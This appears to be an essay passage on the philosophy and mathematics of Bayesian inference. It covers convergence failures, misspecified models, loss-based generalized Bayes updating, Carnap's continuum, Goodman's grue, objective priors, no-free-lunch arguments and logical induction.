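In these cases, the estimate is nearly the same as if the person had assumed that the errors follow the Cauchy distribution exactly. The likelihood of θ is then a product of terms 1/[1 + (x − θ)²], one for each measurement x. Suppose the true value of θ is 0 and every error is either 2 or −2. After one measurement of each kind, the likelihood is proportional to 1/25 at θ = 0 and to 1/16 at θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73. After a hundred measurements, half of each kind, the likelihood of 1.73 is about 5 billion times that of the true value. Each surplus measurement of 2 multiplies the odds on 1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, so the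 estimate jumps whenever the more common measurement switches between 2 and −2. Diaconis and Freedman smooth out a case like this one to get their three peaks.

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem that, according to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), improves on Doob's theorem by guaranteeing convergence at specific hypotheses. One condition is that the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth in relative entropy. The Dirichlet prior fails this condition when the truth is a smooth distribution, because with probability one it picks a distribution concentrated on separate points, and the relative entropy of a smooth distribution from any of these is infinite.

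Diaconis and Freedman still think that someone who really has a precise prior should use it and update by Bayes' rule. But statisticians usually choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and in problems with many unknowns its arbitrary details can outweigh any amount of data. Diaconis and Freedman therefore recommend testing the prior by computing the posterior for made-up data, then revising the prior if the result looks unreasonable. This advice goes beyond coherence, because a coherent person can skip the check without breaking any axiom.

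### Certainty of success

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Gordon Belot (2013) uses the convergence theorems as an objection to Bayesianism. Suppose a person sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic. The person is open-minded, meaning that whatever they have seen, some further digits would bring their credence in "periodic" to at least 1/2, and others would bring it below 1/2.

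We can build a sequence that makes the person keep changing their mind forever about whether it is periodic. We start with digits that raise their credence that it is periodic to 1/2 or more, continue as some non-periodic sequence would until the credence falls below 1/2, then continue as a periodic sequence would until it rises again, and so on.

Such sequences are typical in one mathematical sense. If two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the second player can make sure that the finished sequence is one of them, whatever the first player does. Yet the person's prior must give these sequences a total probability of zero.

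Belot grants that the same construction defeats every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, but objects that Bayesians must be certain of success. They cannot adopt a prior as the best available and also think there is some chance it will fail. Belot also rejects the view that rational people should avoid open-minded priors. If a physical system may be chaotic, it is odd to insist that some finite record of its behaviour would settle for good whether it is periodic.

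*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies that the worry largely disappears if we apply the theorem to a large but finite number of observations. Suppose someone gives credence 1/2 to a sequence being fair coin tosses and 1/2 to it being an endless run of 1s. They give probability 1/2048 to the tosses being fair and the first ten all coming up 1. In that case they would be 99.9 per cent confident of the wrong answer. The probability of being misled in this way shrinks as the number of tosses grows but never reaches zero.

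Belot wanted Bayesians to be modest about their eventual success, but the reply shows only that they can be modest about every finite stage of inquiry. They could be modest about eventual success too if they gave up the addition rule for infinite lists of exclusive propositions, which de Finetti rejected. The topological result also depends on which problem is being studied. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence is typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which failure is typical.

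### When every hypothesis is false

So far we have assumed that the truth is among the possibilities the person considers. When it is not, statisticians call the model misspecified and hope that the posterior will concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use this example in the first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If the priors are equal, 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to 1 in favour of 0.8, though both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, occurs about 37 per cent of the time.

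Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that something worse can happen with infinitely many hypotheses, which in their problem are classification rules, or classifiers. In one version of the problem, a good classifier is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong in 35 per cent. The bad classifiers are always right about the easy cases, which make up 30 per cent of the total, and guess independently about the rest.

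To give each classifier a likelihood, Grünwald and Langford make the common assumption that its error rate is the same for all inputs. This assumption is false even for the good classifier. Whenever all the bad classifiers agree, they are right, so if the good one disagrees with them, one can tell from the inputs that it is wrong.

About 0.7m of the first m cases are hard. A bad classifier guesses all of these correctly with probability about 2^(−0.7m), so we can expect one with a perfect record among roughly the first 2^(0.7m) on the list. The prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1 divided by a classifier's position.

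| | Good classifier | Luckiest bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors so far | 20% | none |
| Prior | fixed | about 2^(−0.70m) |
| Likelihood | about 2^(−0.72m) | about 1 |
| Errors on new cases | 20% | 35% |

For large m, the product of prior and likelihood is higher for the lucky classifier than for the good one. The lucky classifier soon makes mistakes, but by then another has taken its place, so the most probable classifier is a bad one however much data arrives. With a small change to the problem, averaging the predictions of all the classifiers does no better, and a two-part version of minimum description length also fails. This can happen even when the good classifier's prior is 0.99. Any positive prior would have been enough if the hypothesis based on that classifier were true.

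Grünwald and Langford show that penalizing low priors more heavily solves the problem. Their method adds √[(−ln prior + ln m) / 2m] to each classifier's past error rate and selects the classifier with the lowest total. The lucky classifier's total approaches 0.49, while the good one's approaches 0.20. They answer the objection that Bayesian inference wasn't designed for false models by pointing out that people use it with such models all the time. They concede that their way of assigning likelihoods is more common for classifiers with graded outputs than for yes-or-no ones.

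### Data that are too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same problem in ordinary linear regression. Their models used weighted sums of 0 to 50 quantities, called predictors, and assumed that the noise in the outcome has the same variance everywhere.

In the simulated data, a coin toss determined how each point was generated. On heads, every predictor and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The model with four predictors therefore contained the correct formula for the average outcome, and only its assumption about noise was false.

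Averaged over 30 runs, the Bayesian predictions had about three times the squared error of the best model until there were about 100 data points. The posterior favoured models with far too many predictors and was overconfident about how well they would predict. Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but more slowly when the researchers allowed 100 predictors. It did very well when the noise really was constant. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems with the uneven noise.

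The zero points do harm even though they lie exactly on the correct line. All the regression formulas nearly agree when the predictors are zero and differ elsewhere, so the posterior's average of many formulas behaves like a model whose noise is small at zero and large everywhere else. No single hypothesis can do this. The average predicts the data better than the best hypothesis by logarithmic loss, even though the formulas in it are poor. The version of the paper published in 2017 calls this "hypercompression". It does not violate the guarantee for mixtures, which limits only logarithmic loss. Grünwald and van Ommen consider standard Bayesian inference perfectly adequate for people who care about that loss.

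Their remedy for squared error is to raise every likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate. Bayes' rule is the case w = 1, and when w = 0 the data have no effect. A lower w gives the prior more influence. In the classifier problem, setting w = 1/2 increases the good classifier's likelihood to about 2^(−0.36m) but leaves the lucky classifier's prior at 2^(−0.70m).

Their SafeBayes method chooses w by trying values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, averages the logarithmic losses of the individual hypotheses on the next outcome, weighted by the posterior so far, and adds up these averages. It then picks the value with the lowest total. This penalizes a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree. In an example with 100 points and curves in place of straight lines, SafeBayes chose a w of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice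 as many points to reach the same squared error as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points contain little information.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that how much the problem matters in real data needs further study. They add in their supplementary material that the remedy also fails under some forms of misspecification.

### Updating by loss

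A more general rule replaces the likelihood altogether. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose

new weight of H ∝ prior weight of H × exp(−w × loss of H on the data)

If the loss is −ln P(E | H), the last factor is the likelihood raised to the power w. But the loss does not have to come from a probability. To estimate the median income in a city, one can use the distance between each observed income and the proposed median as the loss, without any hypothesis about how incomes are distributed.

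The derivation treats updating as a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. It chooses the distribution p that minimizes

w × Σ p(i) × loss(i) + D(p, prior)

where D is relative entropy. The solution has the same form as a maximum entropy distribution, with w in place of λ. Other measures of divergence would give other rules, but Bissiri and colleagues also require coherence, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating once on the sum of the losses. This leaves only relative entropy, up to a constant factor.

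Coherence leads to an exponential update. Suppose an update multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by g(d), where d is the difference between their losses. Coherence then requires g(d₁ + d₂) = g(d₁) × g(d₂), and the only continuous positive functions with this property are exponentials.

For example, suppose two hypotheses start with even odds, and the evidence favours the first by 9 to 1. With w = 0.5, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1. If another piece of evidence then favours the second hypothesis by 4 to 1, the odds fall to 3 to 2. Taking the evidence in the opposite order gives 1 to 2 and then 3 to 2. Taking it all at once gives the square root of 9/4, or 3 to 2 again. Unlike Douven's bonus rule, this method satisfies Jaynes's requirement that every route lead to the same result.

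### Whether this breaks uniqueness

If the 9 to 1 ratio comes from the person's own conditional credences, their credence in the first hypothesis given the evidence is 0.9. Planning to move to 0.75 instead exposes them to the sure loss Lewis described, so the general rule is not a second coherent way to update the same credences.

However, the argument depends on those conditional credences, and someone who believes none of the hypotheses may not have them. In the coin example again, a person who thinks that the probability of heads is neither 0.2 nor 0.8 might give each hypothesis a weight of 1/2 for being nearer the truth. If they consider all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely, their credence in heads, supposing that 0.8 is nearer, is 0.75, not 0.8. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, conditioning on their own credences gives odds of only about 5 to 1 that 0.8 is nearer. Bayes' rule with the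 two hypotheses' likelihoods, which they do not believe, gives about a million to 1, and w = 0.5 gives about a thousand to 1.

Conditioning is far more sensible here than either alternative, which favours the Bayesian side. No fixed w would match it, because the right discount grows with the number of tosses. But conditioning requires a prior over all the biases. In a regression with 50 predictors and noise of an unknown kind, hardly anyone has such detailed opinions, and Diaconis and Freedman's examples show the danger of filling in the details mechanically.

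*Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) likewise notes that loss-based updating produces a probability distribution that need not come from conditioning any joint model of the data and the unknown quantity. If the learning rate is fixed and the losses are additive, updating in steps still gives the same result as updating all at once. SafeBayes re-estimates the learning rate w as data arrive, so it keeps this agreement only by going back to the original prior each time.

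Betting can still cause trouble if the person uses the weights to set prices for future observations. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, the two hypotheses start with equal weights, and w = 0.5. Averaging the hypotheses gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on the first toss and 0.41 for heads on both, so a $1 bet on a second head, cancelled if the first toss is tails, should cost 82 cents. But after one head, the weights are 3 to 1 and the person will pay only 70 cents for the same bet.

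They could avoid a sure loss by pricing two heads at 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and longer sequences in the same way. These prices are coherent, but they give heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.063 and heads-tails-heads 0.075, although each hypothesis gives both orders the same probability. These predictions therefore depend on the order of the data, even though the weights do not.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (2026) distinguishes "belief posteriors" from "decision posteriors", which guide choices without representing anyone's credences. On this view, loss-based updating does not compete with conditioning as a rule for credences. But loss-based updating does count against the claim that probability theory is the whole method of inference, because people can use it to learn from data when they have no suitable credences to condition.

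### Choosing the learning rate

Probability theory fixes w at 1 when the likelihoods are genuine, but it does not fix w for an arbitrary loss. Every positive w satisfies coherence, so coherence does not fix it either. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* treats the choice of w as part of specifying the decision. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025), for example, selects w with a scoring rule that rewards accurate estimates of a cause's effect and intervals that contain the truth about as often as they should.

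*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes this work as part of a growing field called "generalized Bayes" or "post-Bayes". One branch, generalized variational inference, lets the user choose the loss and the measure of divergence separately. Bissiri and colleagues' result implies that users who replace relative entropy may no longer get the same answer from updating in steps as from updating all at once, but they can gain robustness to a false model. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that guarantees about future error are also available for loss-based updating, even without a likelihood.

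Another proposal, in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025), is to infer w along with the other unknowns. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments are a reason for caution, because when they chose w by the usual Bayesian criterion, it tended to stay close to 1 and did not improve the predictions.

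## What coherence leaves undetermined

When the likelihoods are genuine and the learning rate is 1, people with different priors can still draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Rudolf Carnap tried to narrow the choice of priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a new form of inductive logic. One result was a formula that shows how much choice remains even among people who reason in much the same way.

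### Carnap's continuum

Suppose each observation has one of k possible results, and result i has come up n_i times in n observations. The probability that the next observation has result i is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ determines how slowly a person learns. The person predicts as if they had added λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the k results, to the real ones. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the probability of another head is 0.90 if λ is 0, 0.83 if it is 2, and 0.63 if it is 20. If λ is infinite, the probability stays at 1/2 however the coin lands.

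All of these credences are coherent, though λ = 0 is a borderline case. With λ = 0, after a single head the next toss has probability 1 of landing heads, so if it lands tails, conditioning on that result is undefined. Setting λ = 0.01 avoids this problem and also gives 0.90.

Even a credence of 0.10 in heads is coherent. Someone might think the results behave like a shuffled pack of twenty cards, ten marked "heads" and ten marked "tails". After nine heads and one tail, only one of the ten remaining cards is marked "heads". (The formula gives this answer with λ = −20.) This reasoning is right for the cards but strange for a coin, and the axioms permit it in both cases.

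The logician William Ernest Johnson derived the formula before Carnap. He assumed that the order of the results makes no difference, and that the probability of a result depends only on how often it has come up and on the total number of observations. For a die, the second assumption means that the probability of a six does not depend on how the other rolls were divided among the other faces. For a coin, it adds nothing, because the number of heads and the number of tosses already determine the number of tails. Paris's *An Observation on Carnap's Continuum and Stochastic Independencies* therefore states the result for languages with at least two predicates, which sort things into at least four kinds. Johnson's assumptions do not determine the value of λ.

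*Confirming universal generalizations* (1996) describes a common criticism of the continuum, that it gives no weight to the possibility that an event that has always occurred will always occur. The ornithologist's uniform prior, which corresponds to λ = 2, has this problem. Giving "all ravens are black" some prior weight of its own solves it, but then the formula no longer holds.

*Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) considers choosing λ by using an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. It would be unreasonable to adopt a method if, by its own estimates, a rival is more accurate. Under certain assumptions, exactly one value of λ passes this test, but that value is sometimes 0, which the paper treats as unreasonable. It suggests reconsidering the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. But if we measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring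 rule, every coherent method is the most accurate by its own estimates, so the test eliminates none of them.

### Grue

People who agree on λ can still disagree because they classify things differently. In the late 1940s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

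Suppose we have examined ten emeralds before that date and all were green, and therefore also grue. If we sort emeralds into green and not green, with λ = 2, the probability that the next one, examined after the date, will be green is 11/12, or 0.92. If we sort them into grue and not grue, the probability that it will be grue is 0.92. But a grue emerald first examined after the date is blue, so the probability that the next one will be green is at most 0.08.

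The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* argues that references to time do not disqualify a concept, since cosmologists can reasonably generalize about what happens within 30 milliseconds of the big bang. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", its counterpart with the colors swapped, would also need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

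Howson (2000) argues in *Hume's Problem* that, for a Bayesian, the observations cannot change the odds between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", because both hypotheses give the observations a probability of 1. If we start at a thousand to one in favour of green, we stay there. The online essay *The New Riddle of Induction* proposes that people can give more credence to the view that their own colour words are the neutral ones. This may be sensible, but it is another judgement that has to go into the prior.

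### Indifference and objective priors

The principle of indifference is the oldest attempt to fix the prior, but the resulting prior depends on which cases we treat as equally likely. For a series of coin tosses, these could be the possible numbers of heads, which leads to Carnap's formula with λ = 2, or the possible sequences of heads and tails, which makes λ infinite.

Objective Bayesians have proposed more careful rules, but these also disagree about the coin. In 1968 Jaynes derived a prior over its bias for someone who does not even know whether both results are possible. Its density is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], where θ is the probability of heads, and it corresponds to λ = 0. Jeffreys' prior, which comes from requiring the same answer however we rescale the bias, corresponds to λ = 1.

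| Prior | λ | Heads on the next toss after 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaynes's prior for complete ignorance | 0 | 0.90 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 1 | 0.86 |
| All biases equally likely | 2 | 0.83 |
| All sequences equally likely | infinite | 0.50 |

Jaynes could explain part of this disagreement as a difference in information. Observing one head and one tail turns his prior for complete ignorance into the uniform prior over biases, so the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both results can happen. His requirement that people with the same information have the same credences goes beyond coherence. But to apply it, we still have to decide which prior expresses a given state of information, and Norton objects in *Why Not Bayes* that the rules for deciding this are arbitrary.

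The philosopher Jon Williamson adds two requirements to the axioms. Credences should fit known frequencies as far as the evidence goes, and should otherwise be as close to uniform as possible. One way to apply this to the coin is to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of heads, which runs from about 0.55 to almost 1, and choose the value closest to 1/2. That gives 0.55, but an 80 per cent interval gives 0.66. Someone therefore has to choose the confidence level, and a higher level gives a more cautious credence, closer to 1/2.

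Indifference can also produce strong conclusions from almost no evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used it in an argument about why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world contains nothing, while infinitely many contain something, so if we spread our credence roughly evenly over the worlds, the probability that there is nothing is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy because no known fact supports treating the worlds as equally probable.

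Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, aims to make the principle of indifference part of logic. Ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle, because it deals with sets of outcomes and not with a person's premises about them. Swanson builds a formal language with nine rules of inductive inference. This system agrees with ordinary probability theory but can express more. Its version of indifference concerns permutations of the symbols. For instance, if swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves all our premises unchanged, it should leave the probabilities unchanged too. This gives an exact meaning to having no reason to favour one case over another. But the available swaps depend on the symbols in the language, so Goodman's problem of choosing the language remains.

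### Counting all the sequences

A counting argument shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Take any rule that predicts each digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. If we know the rule and which of its predictions were right, we can reconstruct the sequence one digit at a time. Each pattern of right and wrong predictions therefore belongs to exactly one sequence.

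There are 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits. Every rule for predicting each digit from the ones before it gets all ten right in exactly one of these sequences, and exactly five right in 252. Over all the sequences, predicting the more common digit so far does no better than predicting the less common one. If all sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average. Machine learning researchers call results like this "no-free-lunch" theorems.

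So neither logic nor coherence can show that one way of predicting will be right more often than another. But the argument does not show that all methods are equally good in practice. Treating all sequences as equally likely is itself a choice of prior, the one with infinite λ. Under this prior, nearly every sequence lacks a usable pattern. In any given code, fewer than one in 500,000 sequences of 100 binary digits can be described in 80 binary digits or fewer. Someone who thinks the world contains more regularity than that has no reason to accept the prior.

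The tie between methods also disappears if the predictions are probabilities. Under logarithmic loss, always predicting 1/2 does better, on average over all the sequences, than any method that ever predicts anything else. Sterkenburg notes that an exact no-free-lunch result depends on the learning problem and on what counts as success, and that modest enough kinds of success need no restrictive assumption. The guarantee for mixtures is an example, since it holds on every sequence but only ensures that a mixture does nearly as well as the best predictor in it.

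### Norton's incompleteness argument

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no useful calculus of inductive inference is complete. In a complete calculus, the logical relations among the propositions would be enough to determine how strongly each one supports the others. If he is right, we cannot learn the prior from evidence without relying on some outside assumption. If a prior that favours simple curves rests on the assumption that nature favours them, we can add that assumption to the propositions under study and look for evidence about it, but however many assumptions we add in this way, we will still need something from outside.

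In his example, the police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh, and then learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port, which excludes Pittsburgh. The other three cities have the same logical relations to the evidence, since every entailment still holds if we swap, say, "Boston" and "New York". A calculus that uses only logical relations must therefore give the three cities equal support, which in probability theory is 1/3 each.

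To do better, the police list possible hideouts. With ten in each of the three cities, each city still gets 1/3. But if the thief has a confederate at police headquarters who divides the Boston hideouts more finely, until there are 1,000, the probability of Boston rises to 1000/1020, or about 0.98. The confederate could have done the same for New York. A longer list may reflect more places to hide, or it may merely divide one penthouse into its four corners. The logical relations are the same in both cases, so the calculus provides no way to distinguish them.

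Norton requires that further subdivision eventually stop affecting the strengths of support. A calculus that relies only on logical relations can meet this requirement only if all its strengths of support approach the same value, which makes it useless. *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (2019) gives the formal proof, which also covers calculi other than probability. Norton also describes a logic in which learning that the thief is in a port supports "Boston" (1/3) more than "Boston or Pittsburgh" (1/6), whereas probability theory gives both 1/3. The confederate can manipulate this logic in the same way.

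Norton concludes that inductive inferences depend on facts about their subject, such as the thief's habits, and that different subjects may need different calculi. To be inductive, a calculus must rule out or discount some logically possible courses of events, so it suits only the parts of the world where those restrictions hold.

One Bayesian reply is that a longer list of hideouts is new information and ought to change the probabilities, as it would change Van Horn's numerical values. This is plausible for extra hideouts but not for the corners of a penthouse. Subjective Bayesians can reply more easily because they never expected logical relations to determine the prior. They can give each port a credence of 1/3 directly and divide Boston's share among any number of hideouts without changing the credence for any port.

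Norton objects that the credences allowed by the subjective reply mix evidence with opinion. Evidence that favours a hypothesis by a million to one leaves a person at even odds if they started at a million to one against it. For fixed likelihoods above zero, one can reach any posterior by choosing a suitable prior, much as Douven's device uses a prior to reproduce the results of the bonus rule. The credences do mix the two, but many Bayesians do not regard this as a defect.

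### Probability as a logic of consistency

Howson accepts that no sound argument leads from observations alone to predictions. Any sound argument from observations to predictions also needs an assumption that gives some possibilities more weight than others, and in Bayesian inference the prior contains that assumption. Howson compares this to deductive logic, which nobody criticizes for failing to supply true premises. He writes that "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out". Synthetic judgements are claims that logic alone cannot settle.

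Howson also calls the probability axioms complete, in a sense compatible with Norton's claim that they do not determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Howson means that credences are consistent, in the sense of giving fair odds that fit together, exactly when they obey the axioms. The axioms therefore include every requirement of consistency, and any rule for choosing an objective prior goes beyond logic.

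The comparison with deduction leads Howson to reject conditioning as a general rule. Suppose you believe today that if A is true then so is B, and tomorrow you learn A. You might conclude that B is true or give up the conditional. It would be inconsistent only to keep the conditional and A while denying B. Similarly, after learning E, you must make your old credence in H given E your new credence in H only if learning E has not changed that conditional credence. Sometimes you cannot consistently keep the old conditional credence. For example, you may be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 but suspect that a demon will one day confuse you and lower your credence to 0.9. If you notice that this has happened, conditioning on that fact would make you certain that 2 + 2 = 4, although your credence is now 0.9.

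de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, reconstructs a bolder view from Howson's remarks, in which conditioning is a justified rule for changing beliefs even if the beliefs themselves need no justification. Her objection is that conditioning tells people to keep as much of their prior as the evidence allows. If the prior is only a prejudice, it is hard to see why they should.

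The objection depends on how we state the rule. If the rule is "If you have this prior, you ought to adopt that posterior", a prejudiced person ought to adopt a prejudiced conclusion. If it is "You ought not to combine this prior with a different posterior", they may revise the prior instead. De Canson argues that only the first version prescribes what to infer, and that it assumes the prior deserves respect. The second version fits Howson's comparison with deduction better, and is the one that the sure-loss and accuracy-dominance arguments support. But under it, a person may respond to unwelcome evidence by changing the prior.

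### Reasoners who do not know all logical truths

Real people also cannot be fully coherent, because they cannot be certain of every logical truth. Most people would give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a particular, very remote decimal digit of π is a 7. But mathematics determines the digit, so if we count its theorems as logical truths, the only coherent credence is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. The advice to be coherent does not help someone who cannot calculate the digit.

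Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such reasoners in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where each share pays $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share, while a separate program slowly lists proven theorems. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

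This weakens the ban on sure losses. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell both every day and gain 10 cents a day, so the prices can be incoherent for a while but not forever. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard, and that its prices become coherent in the limit. If a simple procedure generates a series of theorems, the program learns to price them near $1, often long before their proofs appear. If no efficient method predicts certain digits of π better than chance, the price of each possible value approaches 10 cents.

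The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and its theorems guarantee little about the probabilities it assigns at any particular step. Many algorithms meet the same standard, and they can permanently assign different probabilities to statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. Logical induction therefore relaxes the demand for coherence without removing the freedom to choose a prior.

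### New hypotheses

Even a reasoner who knew every logical truth could update their credence only in hypotheses they had thought of. Suppose someone draws ten violet balls in a row from the three-ball urn, replacing each one. The odds in favour of two violet balls over one are now 1,024 to 1, so the person's credence in two is 0.999. Then a friend suggests that all three balls might be violet, which the person had not considered.

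Suppose the person decides that "all three are violet" deserved a prior of 0.01, with the rest divided equally between the two old hypotheses. The posterior of the new hypothesis is then about 0.54, and the person's credence that exactly two balls are violet falls from 0.999 to 0.46, although they have drawn no more balls. Conditioning did not produce this change, because the new hypothesis was not among the original possibilities. Conditioning also could not have established that 0.01 was the right prior.

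Bayesians can allow for hypotheses they have not thought of by reserving some credence for "something else". But this catch-all has no definite likelihood, because the probability of ten violet draws under it depends on what the something else is. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis from the start, but the prior itself cannot be computed.

Peirce described the missing step as a form of inference he called abduction. We observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Norton's chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that Peirce did not define "surprising" or "a matter of course". Peirce's schema also starts from a hypothesis that someone has already thought of. The same chapter discusses the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of "unconceived alternatives".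 Scientists who accept the best available theory usually assume that there is no better one they haven't thought of, which is hard to justify. A Bayesian who gives the available theories a total credence of 1 makes the same assumption.
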